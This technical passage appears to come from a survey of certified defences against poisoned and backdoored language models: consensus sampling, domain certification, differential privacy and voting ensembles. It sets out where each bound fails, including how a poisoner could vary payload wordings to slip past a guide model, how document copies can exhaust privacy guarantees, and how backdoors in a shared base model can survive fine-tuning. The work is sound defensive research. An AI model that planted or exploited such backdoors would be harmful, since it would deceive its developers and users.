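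Kalai and colleagues show that one response can reveal at most log₂(N + 1) bits after N attempts, or 2.3 bits after four. At that rate, the 67-bit number in their image test could leak in full across 29 responses. Cohen also reports an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on a variant of Vyas and colleagues' method for images. They asked repeatedly and kept the closest match, which raised the rate of copying from 0.40% to 13.64%.

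Presumably, a poisoned model could exploit the same gap by slightly biasing every answer while keeping each one within the bound. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of training data on the model itself, doesn't weaken as users ask more questions.

### The four test backdoors

Consensus sampling handles nonsense well without requiring a definition of it. Clean models give any particular string of random fragments almost no probability, so the program rejects it. Poisoned models that produce different gibberish don't give one another's outputs enough probability to prevent this. If the answer should have been long, the program will probably abstain.

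The bound also works well against attacks that remove refusals, because refusals are short and often stock phrases, so the outputs of clean models overlap more. If the untouched models would comply with a triggered request once in 1,000 times, the probability of compliance with four attempts is at most four in 1,000. But if the models are badly trained because their shards are small, and they comply 25% of the time, the bound is 100%.

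This is the first guarantee against wrong details that can cover an exploitable flaw without anyone having to recognise it. Kalai and colleagues give hidden flaws in code as a motivation. The bound works best for an unusual flaw that clean models hardly ever write. It guarantees little about common mistakes, and a program several hundred tokens long may never be accepted. The method is much more promising for short answers that contain only a dose or an account number.

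The bound is weakest against slant. If clean models mention Starbucks in 1% of answers, four attempts allow up to 4%. If they mention it in 25%, four attempts allow up to 100%, so the bound excludes nothing. For tone, an attacker can at most pick the warmest of four clean answers, which raises average warmth by about one standard deviation if warmth is normally distributed across answers. A clean model could have written each of these answers, but the company would still benefit from the bias across thousands of them.

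## Bounding outputs for every prompt with a small trusted model

Consensus sampling protects against a backdoor only if enough of the models are clean, so the developer has to assume a limit on how many examples the attacker changed. A developer with one model known to be clean can drop that assumption. Training a large model on only vetted text is rarely practical, but a small model for a narrow subject needs far less data. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use such a model to check a large model's answers. They call the guarantee domain certification, which they adapted from Vyas and colleagues' work on copyright.

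### Checking a large model's answers

Suppose a health service wants a chatbot that answers medical questions and nothing else. The large model, L, can be any language model. The developer trains the small one, called the guide, from scratch on medical text only. For each prompt x, the program then works as follows:

1. The large model writes a complete answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The program computes L(y | x), the probability that the large model gives to this answer after this prompt.
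3. It also computes G(y), the probability that the guide gives to the same text without any prompt.
4. It releases the answer if L(y | x) / G(y) is at most 2ᵏᴺ, where k is a threshold that the developer sets. Otherwise it discards the answer and starts again.
5. After T failed attempts, it abstains.

The limit grows with N because the ratio does. If the large model gives each token of a good answer a probability of 10% and the guide gives it 5%, the ratio is 2 for one token and 1,024 for ten tokens.

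Write M(y | x) for the probability that the whole system returns y. Then, for every prompt x,

M(y | x) ≤ T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y)

The proof starts with a single attempt, in which the large model writes y with probability L(y | x). If the ratio is above the limit, the program never releases y. If the ratio is within the limit, L(y | x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). Either way, the chance of drawing and releasing y in one attempt is at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). There are at most T attempts, so the total chance of releasing y is at most T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input.

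In the medical test, the threshold k that best separated medical from other text was 5.35, so 2ᵏ is about 41. With one attempt, the bound for a text of N tokens is (41 × p)ᴺ, where p is the guide's average probability per token (the geometric mean). If p is one in 1,000 for a text on tax fraud, the bound for 20 tokens is 0.041²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. If p is 5% for a medical answer, the bound is above 1 and does not restrict the answer.

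An off-topic text can therefore get through only if the large model was unlikely to write it. Emde and colleagues give the example "The cow drinks milk". If a prompt orders the model to repeat this sentence, the model is very likely to write it, so the program rejects it. The program may accept the sentence if the prompt is vaguer and asks which animal drinks milk, because the model is then less likely to write it.

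### Any amount of poison and any trigger

Emde and colleagues designed the guarantee for adversarial prompts. Applying it to poisoning is a direct inference from their proof, which doesn't depend on how the large model was trained. The inequality would hold even if the attacker had done all of that training. The guarantee therefore covers any number of poisoned documents, at any stage of the large model's training, and any trigger. By contrast, the guarantees from a vote or from a randomly chosen shard model are useful only up to a limited number of poisoned shards.

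The guide's training data must be clean. If poisoned documents reach the guide, the inequality still holds, but the guide may give the payload a high probability, which would make the bound useless. Emde and colleagues' medical guide would not fully meet this condition if the large model were suspected of being poisoned, because after training the guide on medical questions and answers, they fine-tuned it on the large model's answers to about 100,000 medical questions. If a backdoor's trigger occurred in those questions, the answers could have passed its payload to the guide.

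The program must also score each answer at the temperature it uses for sampling. If it samples at a lower temperature, the large model's most likely texts appear more often than L(y | x) indicates, and the proof fails.

### Results on three subjects

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, they used Llama-3-8B as the large model and a guide with 184 million parameters. They trained the guide for about two hours on eight processors, using about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a biomedical dataset. The off-topic texts came from SQuAD, a collection of general-knowledge questions, with its medical categories removed.

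In all three subjects, with the threshold set to reject 10% of good answers, 95% of the off-topic samples had a bound below one in ten billion. The bounds are this low partly because any particular long text is improbable. A better comparison is with the probability that the large model itself assigns to the text after an ordinary prompt. In the medical test, the median bound was about 24 orders of magnitude lower than that.

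The results were less uniform when the large model wrote the off-topic answers itself. The median bound was 33 orders of magnitude below the model's own probability, but for a tenth of the answers the bound was at least eight orders above that probability. With one attempt, the program accepts any answer whose bound is above the model's own probability, so at least a tenth of the off-topic answers would have got through. A threshold that rejected 20% of good answers brought the share accepted below a tenth.

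A domain certificate of ε means that every text in an off-topic test set has a bound of at most ε. With a single attempt, the method rejected 15% of good answers at a certificate of 0.00001. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the rejections at thresholds above 2 and loosened the bound only fivefold.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Emde and colleagues counted a PubMedQA question as correct only if the large model chose the right option and the program accepted the full written answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% with a certificate of 0.00001, and to 47.7% at one in ten billion. On medical questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, the score was only 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at one in ten billion. The guide had learned from research questions and gave many exam answers a low probability. A developer therefore needs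 clean text that matches the expected answers in style as well as subject.

### From one text to all its wordings

The bound applies to one exact text, and a payload usually has many wordings. For a set E of harmful texts that are all N tokens long, adding up the bounds gives

M(E | x) ≤ T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(E)

With a threshold of 5.35 and 20 tokens, the factor 2ᵏᴺ is about 10³². The bound is below 1 only if the guide's total probability for all the harmful texts is below about 10⁻³². Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute this total, because the set of harmful texts is too large and too hard to describe, so they certify the worst text in a finite test set instead. If a payload had 21 billion wordings, as many as Dreyer and Marcu's typical Arabic sentence, and the probability of each were bounded by one in ten billion, the bounds would add up to 2.1, which rules nothing out because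 a probability can't exceed 1.

The same problem affects Emde and colleagues' advice on choosing ε. For a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year, they recommend a certificate of about 10⁻⁹. That is right for a single text, but if 1,000 off-topic texts each have that bound, it allows about 300 off-topic responses a year.

A poisoner could exploit this gap more easily than someone who controls only the prompt. In the tax-fraud example, the program accepts a text if the large model gives its tokens an average probability of 4.1% or less, which is roughly what each token would get if the model chose evenly among 25 options. A poisoner who trained the model to vary the payload that much would get every version accepted, although each version would keep its bound of 10⁻²⁸. It is hard to write a coherent payload with so many options. But if the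 payload is closer to the chatbot's subject and the guide gives its tokens a probability of one in 100, two or three options per token are enough.

### Context and contradictions

The guide's score ignores the prompt, so an answer can pass when it fits the topic but not the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot might accept "Once a year" as an answer to how often one should shower, because it is a good answer to how often a tax report is due. They suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

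They also expect a small guide to miss the difference between similar sentences with opposite meanings. They think the method can probably keep a model from writing about other subjects but can't by itself make the model behave well.

In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) start from a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, so that the guide has more general knowledge. They fine-tune it to score medical answers high and other answers low. They report that, across eight test settings, two of their four variants gave tighter bounds and rejected off-topic text better than the original method.

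This exchange is risky against poisoning because the guide now depends on a large pretraining dataset that the developer has not vetted. An attacker who publishes poison on the web could reach both models. Hiding the prompt from the guide would not be enough, since a backdoored large model could write the trigger at the start of its answer and activate the same backdoor in the guide. One of the two better variants also replaces the guide's probability with a classifier's score. The inequality still holds for each text, because it needs only a number that doesn't depend on the prompt. But these scores need not sum to 1 over all texts, so we can infer even less from them about a set of texts.

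### Other uses of a trusted model

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) limits the whole output distribution instead of single texts. At each token, its program mixes the large model's probabilities with those of a small model trained only on openly licensed text. It keeps the mixture's average log-ratio to the small model within a budget and carries any unused budget forward. This guarantee also holds for every prompt, and its proof doesn't depend on the large model's training either. The small model does read the prompt, so it can use context.

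Pairing Llama 3.1 70B with a model of 1.8 billion parameters made generation only about 1.1 times slower. At a setting that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, 53% of the claims in generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the small model alone. However, the budget is a loose limit on backdoors. The smallest budget tested was 0.1 per token, which adds up to 20 over an answer of the maximum length, 200 tokens. A total of 20 (in natural logarithms) places no limit on any behaviour that the small model shows in more than about two in a billion answers, by the argument that Vijayavallabh applied to copyright budgets.

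Two other methods have been tested on actual backdoors, though neither had a comparable bound in those tests. *CleanGen* (2024) compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a reference model give each token, and substitutes the reference model's token when the suspect model's probability is far higher. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), this method, with a trusted reference model trained for the same task, cut one backdoor's success rate in Llama 2 from 90% to zero with almost no change in quality. *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model* blended a poisoned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a clean 7-billion-parameter model. With 60% of the weight on the clean model, a score for overlap with the planted insults fell from 62.9 to 9.9, while accuracy on a logic test fell from 40% to 35%.

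Some recent bounds need no trusted model but cover only the prompts tested. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of harmful output for a given prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) computes bounds that hold with certainty for each prompt, but its statistical guarantees for a whole population of prompts rest on a random sample, which would probably miss a rare trigger.

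### The four test backdoors

The nonsense backdoor is the most extreme case of the gap between bounding one text and bounding many. Each particular string of random fragments has a minuscule bound, but the program can still accept such strings because it checks only the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and gibberish is improbable under both. If the poisoned model chooses evenly among 50,000 fragments, the program accepts the result as long as the guide gives each fragment a probability of at least one in two million on average. Emde and colleagues don't certify against meaningless text because they consider it to do little harm. A developer who wants to stop it can reject any answer whose probability under the guide alone is too low.

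The method works best against refusal removal when the harmful request is off-topic. A backdoor might make a medical chatbot explain how to build a bomb, but the guide was not trained on such text, and at the best threshold the program rejected 99% of off-topic samples from the dataset. Advice on lethal doses is much closer to the guide's training data, so the method protects less well against it. A general-purpose assistant has no narrow subject, so its developer would have to vet data on every subject it may discuss.

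A wrong detail usually leaves the text on topic. The guide gives "2.2 g" and "2.3 g" nearly the same probability, so if the bound is above 1 for ordinary medical answers, it is also above 1 for the answer with the wrong dose. The same problem would arise for a guide trained on clean programs when an exploitable flaw looks like normal code.

A slanted answer can pass because the limit applies to the whole answer. At a threshold of 5.35, a 100-token answer may have a ratio of up to 2⁵³⁵. If the medical content accounts for 2¹⁰⁰ of that, the large model can easily add a mention of Starbucks. Even if the guide gives the name a probability of only one in 100 million, the mention multiplies the ratio by at most about 2²⁷. A short off-topic payload inside a long medical answer can pass in the same way. A warmer tone towards one drug company would hardly change the ratio.

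## Differential privacy as a limit on what poisoned data can change

A trusted guide restricts what a large model can release, however the model was trained. Differential privacy acts earlier, by limiting how much a few training examples can affect the model. Its original purpose is to stop a model from revealing personal data, but it also limits the effect of a poisoned example, because the model barely depends on any one example.

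A randomised training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example and any set A of possible models,

P(model in A | D′) ≤ e^ε × P(model in A | D) + δ

The parameter ε limits the factor by which one example can change a probability, and δ allows a small additional change. Smaller values give a stronger guarantee. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that picking a shard model at random fits the same definition, with ε = 0 and δ = 1/S.

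DP-SGD, the usual method for training a neural network privately, alters ordinary training in two places. A gradient lists the small changes to a model's weights that would make it fit an example better.

1. Draw a random batch, in which each training example has the same small chance of appearing.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit to that limit.
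4. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and update the weights.
5. Repeat with a new batch.

Clipping limits how much any single example can change the weights, and the noise hides most of the change that remains. Each training step causes some privacy loss, and the developer adds up the losses from all the steps to get the final ε and δ.

### From one changed example to many

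An attacker who makes r insertions and deletions can be thought of as moving from the clean dataset to the poisoned one in r steps, each changing one example. The definition applies at every step. After two steps, the probability of an event is at most e^ε × (e^ε × p + δ) + δ, where p is its probability under clean training. After r steps,

P(event with poison) ≤ e^(rε) × P(event without) + δ × (e^(rε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

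With δ close to zero, the first term is the important one. The table gives the factor e^(rε).

| Changed examples | ε = 2 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| 250 | 10²¹⁷ | 72 billion | 9.5 |

A developer needs an ε of about 0.009 to keep the effect of 250 poisoned examples, the number in Souly and colleagues' experiments, within a factor of 10.

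The event can be anything computed from the model, such as an insecure line of code on a particular prompt or an average tone over 10,000 answers. Nobody has to name the harm in advance, decide which answers mean the same thing, or get several models to agree. The bound covers everything the model will ever write, so further questions and later training on clean data don't weaken it.

The event can be "the model has a trigger, on any prompt, that makes it comply with harmful requests". A certificate from a vote can't cover this event, because it applies to only one prompt. But the bound is informative only if clean training rarely produces such a model. If clean models also have some phrase that gets them to comply, the event is nearly certain even without poison, so the bound can't rule it out.

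### Which probability the bound limits

The probabilities in the bound are taken over the random batches and noise in training and the random choice of tokens in the answer. They describe what the training procedure tends to produce, so the bound does not certify the particular model a developer ends up with.

Suppose a model trained on clean data would comply with some triggered request 0.1% of the time, averaged over training runs, and the bound allows ten times that, or 1%, with poisoned data. Every training run might yield a model that complies once in 100 answers, or 99 runs in 100 might yield a model that never complies and the last a model that always does. The developer has one model and can't tell from the bound which case applies. But the chance of having trained a model that complies at least half the time is no more than 2%, since a higher chance would push the average above 1%.

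The noise must also stay secret until the attacker has chosen the poison, because an attacker who knew the random seed could design poison for that exact training run. A certified vote, by contrast, needs fixed seeds. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one with the best test scores must allow for up to ten times the risk.

A developer can certify the result for a single prompt by training many differentially private models and taking a majority vote. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* certifies image labels this way. For text, the models could vote on whether to refuse. If 95% of training runs produce a model that refuses, then with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, 23 changes to the training data can raise the share that complies from 5% to at most 49.9%, so most models would still refuse. Each model trains on all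 the data, unlike the models in Deep Partition Aggregation, which each train on a single shard.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also improves on the step-by-step bound by analysing the noise directly for each combination of additions and removals. It finds that an earlier certificate of this kind did not account for how the combined influence of the poisoned examples grows with their number. Its experiments are on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The certificates that Rose and Oprea (2026) trace back through this line of work in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* are also for classifiers. The basic bound extends to free text without a new proof, because an answer, like a class label, is computed from the model.

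### Attacks on private training

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved the bound for an attacker who wants to reduce some quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and a model the attacker prefers. If the quantity is never negative and δ is zero, an attacker who changes k items cannot reduce its average below e^(−kε) times the clean value, where modifying an item counts as one change. With ε = 0.1, an attacker must change at least 24 items to cut the average to a tenth. When δ is zero, the bound also guarantees that the attacker cannot reduce a positive average to zero, but a positive δ removes that guarantee.

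They then attacked simple private models. Their attack picks the k training items that seem to have the most influence, then repeatedly adjusts them to lower the attacker's average loss. On medical data from 310 patients, with ε = 0.1, it made a private classifier favour the label "normal" for ten patients with abnormal spines. On data from 1,598 wines, with ε = 1, changing 100 items substantially raised the predicted quality of a bad wine.

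The attacks always fell short of what the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is either because the bound uses only the privacy guarantee and ignores how the model learns, or because better attacks exist. The bound is also very permissive at these budgets. It allows the same factor of 22,000 for 100 changes at ε = 0.1 as for five changes at ε = 2, so an attack can succeed while staying far below the limit.

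Tests on neural networks have given mixed results. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, put a trigger patch on half the images in one class of CIFAR-10 and relabelled them. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 98.1% of triggered test images. More noise in DP-SGD lowered both this rate and the accuracy on clean images, and the balance between the two depended on the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights. The attack changed about 2,500 images, far too many for the theorem to explain any protection. Razmi and colleagues cite Jagielski and Oprea, who argued earlier that the protection might come from settings other than the noise.

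Light noise may not help at all. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) tested DP-SGD with a small amount of noise against an attack that makes a classifier mislabel one chosen image, and 86.25% of the attacks succeeded. Blending four training images at a time cut the success rate to 5%, but the rate rose to 55% when the attacker designed the poison with the blending in mind. An attacker can't weaken a proved bound by adapting to the defense, but a useful bound requires much more noise.

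### Private language models

The largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start is Google's VaultGemma, with one billion parameters. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The batches are large because the noise matters less when spread over more examples. Google's researchers found that, for the same computing budget, private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual.

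In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. This is reassuring for private data but much less so for poisoning, because an attacker can put the same trigger and payload into as many documents as their budget allows. Under the step-by-step bound, changing 13 sequences is enough to push the δ term above 1, at which point the guarantee no longer rules out any change in the model's behavior.

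An attacker may not even need 13 documents, because the guarantee counts sequences:

- A document of 10,240 tokens fills ten sequences, which at ε = 2 allows a factor of 485 million.
- The training mixture can include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. Seven copies of a one-sequence document allow a factor of 1.2 million.
- Short documents share a sequence with others. If a program packs them in file order, one inserted document can shift the boundaries of every sequence after it, so a single insertion changes many sequences.

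A guarantee for each document or each contributor would avoid these problems, but it would take more noise to reach the same ε.

VaultGemma is already much weaker than a comparable model trained without differential privacy. The first three rows of the table come from the technical report. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), in which each model wrote encyclopedia articles and another model checked the claims.

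| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims, articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims, articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, before the encyclopedia articles used in the test existed. VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles, but it did no better than GPT-2 on science.

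In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining. Google's later work has turned to private fine-tuning, which Sinha (2026) discusses in the talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. Fine-tuning needs less data and computing power than pretraining, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the base model. Privacy also reduces accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on new encyclopedia articles. On AI topics, the share of correct claims was 37.7% without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The base model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%. So the model gained nothing measurable from the AI articles at ε = 8, even though that level still lets one example change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 3,000.

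Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below even that was not enough. The formal bound for 60 examples at ε = 13 is a factor of about 10³³⁸, so the noise can suppress rare associations far more than the theorem guarantees. An attacker would choose examples that are easier to learn than ordinary facts, so a developer can't count on this extra protection. Noise that stops a model from learning a payload from 60 examples also stops it from learning true facts that appear equally rarely.

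### Adding the noise to each answer

Private prediction leaves training unchanged and adds randomness when the models generate text. The developer trains a model on each shard of the data, combines the models' predictions for the next token and randomises the result. *Submix* (2022) describes two simple versions. One averages the models' probabilities and adds noise to the average. The other counts how many models predict each token, adds noise to the counts and picks the token with the highest total.

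For poisoning, this has an advantage over private training. The randomness is new for every answer, so if the shard models are trained deterministically, the bound applies to the system the developer actually has. It also holds at every token regardless of the text so far, which avoids the problem that a certificate for token 20 depends on the first 19. If ε₀ is the privacy cost of one token and δ is zero, the bound for an answer of T tokens is

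P(answer in E | x) with poison ≤ e^(r × T × ε₀) × P(answer in E | x) without

The length of the answer now appears in the exponent. Suppose 500 models vote on each token, and the developer wants to keep the effect of five changes on a 100-token answer within a factor of 10. With noise from a Laplace distribution, a standard choice in differential privacy, one changed vote adds at most 2/b to the exponent per token, where b is the scale of the noise. The total, 2 × 5 × 100 / b, must be at most 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, so b must be at least about 434. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the largest noise value is then typically around 4,500. A random token would almost always beat one that all 500 models had chosen, so the system would write gibberish.

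More refined methods use a public model, one trained without the private data. SubMix, as described in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), blends the ensemble's probabilities with those of a public model, giving the ensemble more weight where its members agree. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, pull each shard model's probabilities towards the public model's, average the results and sample a token. The sampling supplies the randomness, so they don't need to add noise. On large datasets at ε = 8, their method outperformed DP-SGD.

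With a fixed total budget, though, a longer answer leaves less of the budget for each token, so the shard models contribute less and less, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* notes. In the limit, the public model generates the whole answer. That makes sense for privacy, because the public model's data is assumed to be harmless. To protect against poisoning, the public model would have to be as clean as the guide model in domain certification.

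Private prediction can also be done without any training. Wu, Panda and colleagues' scheme does this by splitting the private examples among many prompts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a token-by-token version, in which the privacy loss again adds up over every token and the guarantee covers only the examples in the prompts.

Privacy researchers also have to add up the privacy loss from every answer the system gives, because an observer could combine the answers. A defender against poisoning can often ignore this total, because when the harm is a single bad answer, the bound depends only on the privacy loss from that answer.

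### The four test backdoors

Differentially private training limits gibberish attacks well when only a few sequences are poisoned, because clean models almost never write gibberish. If clean training would lead to gibberish on the triggered prompt one time in a billion, then at VaultGemma's privacy level, five poisoned sequences can raise that chance to at most about two in 100,000, and ten can raise it to at most about 49%. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used are far too many for the guarantee to be useful.

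For refusal removal, the bound covers every wording of a harmful answer, including one that begins with an apology and then complies. But the clean rate is higher, so it takes fewer changes to the training data to raise the bound to 100%. If a cleanly trained model complies once in 1,000 times, the bound at ε = 2 allows a compliance rate of about 40% after three changes and 100% after four. At ε = 0.1, it allows only 0.16% after five changes.

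Differential privacy protects against an exploitable flaw that clean models rarely write as well as it protects against nonsense. It helps less with wrong facts, because the noise it adds in training can itself cause factual errors. More than half of the claims that VaultGemma made about AI topics were wrong without any attack. A bound relative to such a model gives little assurance that a stated dose is correct.

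Slant is the hardest case here, as it was for consensus sampling. If a clean-trained model mentions Starbucks in 25% of its answers about coffee, a factor of 10 doesn't directly limit mentions, because ten times 25% is more than 100%. The definition also applies to the answers that don't mention Starbucks, and their share can't fall below a tenth of 75%, so mentions could still rise to 92.5%. Guaranteeing that mentions stay at or below 30% when 250 examples are changed would require an ε of about 0.0007.

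Unlike most of the other guarantees, the bound applies to tone. Ma and colleagues' theorem limits the average of any score, including how warmly a model describes a company across all its answers. If the average warmth under clean training is 52 out of 100, a factor of 1.1 keeps it below 56.5, while a factor of 10 lets it rise to 95. Ghitu and Wicker's slant attack altered about a tenth of the training data, and no differentially private language model guarantees a factor anywhere near 1.1 when that much of the data is poisoned.

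## When every voter starts from the same pretrained model

A guarantee for private fine-tuning does not cover the base model, and neither do the vote certificates that Ghitu and Wicker computed for language models. In each of their experiments, the shard models were fine-tuned on separate data but started as copies of one pretrained model. If that model already contains a backdoor, the attacker may control every vote without changing any fine-tuning examples.

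Write B for the base model, D for the fine-tuning data and D₁ … D_S for its shards. Fine-tuning turns B and shard Dᵢ into one shard model, and F(B, D, x) is the ensemble's answer to prompt x. A certificate of radius r proves that

F(B, D′, x) = F(B, D, x) whenever D and D′ differ by at most r insertions and deletions

The same B appears on both sides. A developer who worries about pretraining needs a different statement, with a possibly poisoned base B′ on one side and a clean-trained base on the other:

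F(B′, D′, x) = F(B, D, x)

Counting votes can't establish this, because a change to the base can change all S votes at once.

Suppose the fine-tuning data is split into 500 shards of 100 examples, as in the tool-calling experiment, and the base model has a backdoor that makes an agent delete files. Suppose also that the backdoor survives fine-tuning on 100 clean examples. A user asks the agent to read a file, the prompt happens to contain the trigger, and all 500 models vote for deletion. If deletion wins ties, the radius is 250, the largest possible. The certificate is correct, because deletion would still win after any 250 changes to the fine-tuning data, including changes meant to remove the backdoor. A filter that withholds answers with a small radius would let this one through. An attacker who could change only the fine-tuning data would have to poison all 500 shards to get the same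 unanimous vote.

Consensus sampling fails in the same way. If every model gives the payload a probability close to 1, the program accepts it on the first attempt. Domain certification is an exception because its bound holds however the large model acquired its behaviour, as long as the guide is clean.

### Sharing data that the attacker cannot change

The first vote certificates included a version in which the models share a part. Alongside Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi describe a second defence, against attackers who change labels but not images. Each model learns from all the images but only the labels in its own shard. For CIFAR-10, one network learned general image features from the unlabelled images, and each shard model was a small classifier on top of it. This is close to fine-tuning the last layer of a shared base model.

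With 250 shards, sharing features raised the accuracy of a single model from 35% to 86%, and that of the vote from 56% to 90%. The median radius went from 5 insertions or deletions to 124 label changes, one short of the maximum. The original method counts a changed label as a deletion and an insertion, so a radius of 5 covers only two label changes. Nearly all of the larger radius therefore depends on the shared features.

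Levine and Feizi state that this is sound provided the unlabelled data is trustworthy. An attacker who could insert images into that data might alter the shared features, and therefore all 250 models. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates likewise depend on trusting the base model. That trust is much harder to defend for language models, because their pretraining data comes largely from the public web, which outsiders can reach more easily than a developer's fine-tuning data.

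### Whether backdoors survive clean fine-tuning

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors planted by fine-tuning could survive safety training. Hu and colleagues tested backdoors planted during pretraining. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison, and then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a developer who unknowingly starts from a finished model with a backdoor and trains it on clean software tasks. The table gives the share of triggered attempts that produced the payload.

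| Model and backdoor | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B, trigger is a company name in a file path | 3.8% | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B, trigger is a rare string | 0.0% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

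In the pretraining experiment, clean fine-tuning made the backdoor far more active. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the chat format they tested it in. A developer who checked the base model for odd behaviour before fine-tuning could easily have missed the backdoor. The file-path backdoor also worked more often in larger models, rising from 0.7% of attempts at 0.6 billion parameters to 10.9% at 1.7 billion and 50.9% at 4 billion. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests.

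Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor that Zhan and colleagues had planted, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, removed almost none of the rest. But attackers can make a backdoor harder to remove. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened the 7B model's backdoor before handing the model over, it still worked on 76% of triggered inputs after both stages. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of clean fine-tuning, while one designed to persist kept over 99%.

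Training on clean data can even strengthen a backdoor that seems inactive. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) started with models that showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.2% of answers. Reinforcement learning on clean data raised this rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on other inputs. The training rewarded the planted behaviour because it made the models' answers more accurate. When Lai and colleagues planted the behaviour more weakly, the same training did not amplify it. They planted it by supervised fine-tuning, so the result applies to pretraining only by analogy.

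The fine-tuning in a certified ensemble is much lighter, with 100 examples per shard for tool calling, compared with about 143,600 supervised examples in Hu and colleagues' work and 5,000 in Zhan and colleagues'. Less training should leave more of the base model intact, including any backdoor, and training only the last three layers should preserve even more. In a related result, Cui and colleagues found that fine-tuning methods designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks also tended to preserve backdoors.

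None of these experiments put the fine-tuned models to a vote, so a unanimous vote for the payload is a hypothetical worst case. A success rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of the shard models produce the payload on every triggered prompt. A yes-or-no vote among 500 models would then go 400 to 100 against it. Or it could mean that all the models produce the payload on the same fifth of the triggered prompts, and the vote on those prompts would then be unanimous for the payload.

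The rare-string results suggest that the chance of producing the payload depends a good deal on the prompt. Hu and colleagues made 32 attempts at each prompt. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance on every prompt, the payload would have appeared at least once on roughly 40% of prompts, but it appeared on only 10.5%. Those attempts came from one model at a time. Separately fine-tuned copies might differ more, but they would share whatever in the base model makes some prompts more susceptible.

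### How much of the radius comes from the base

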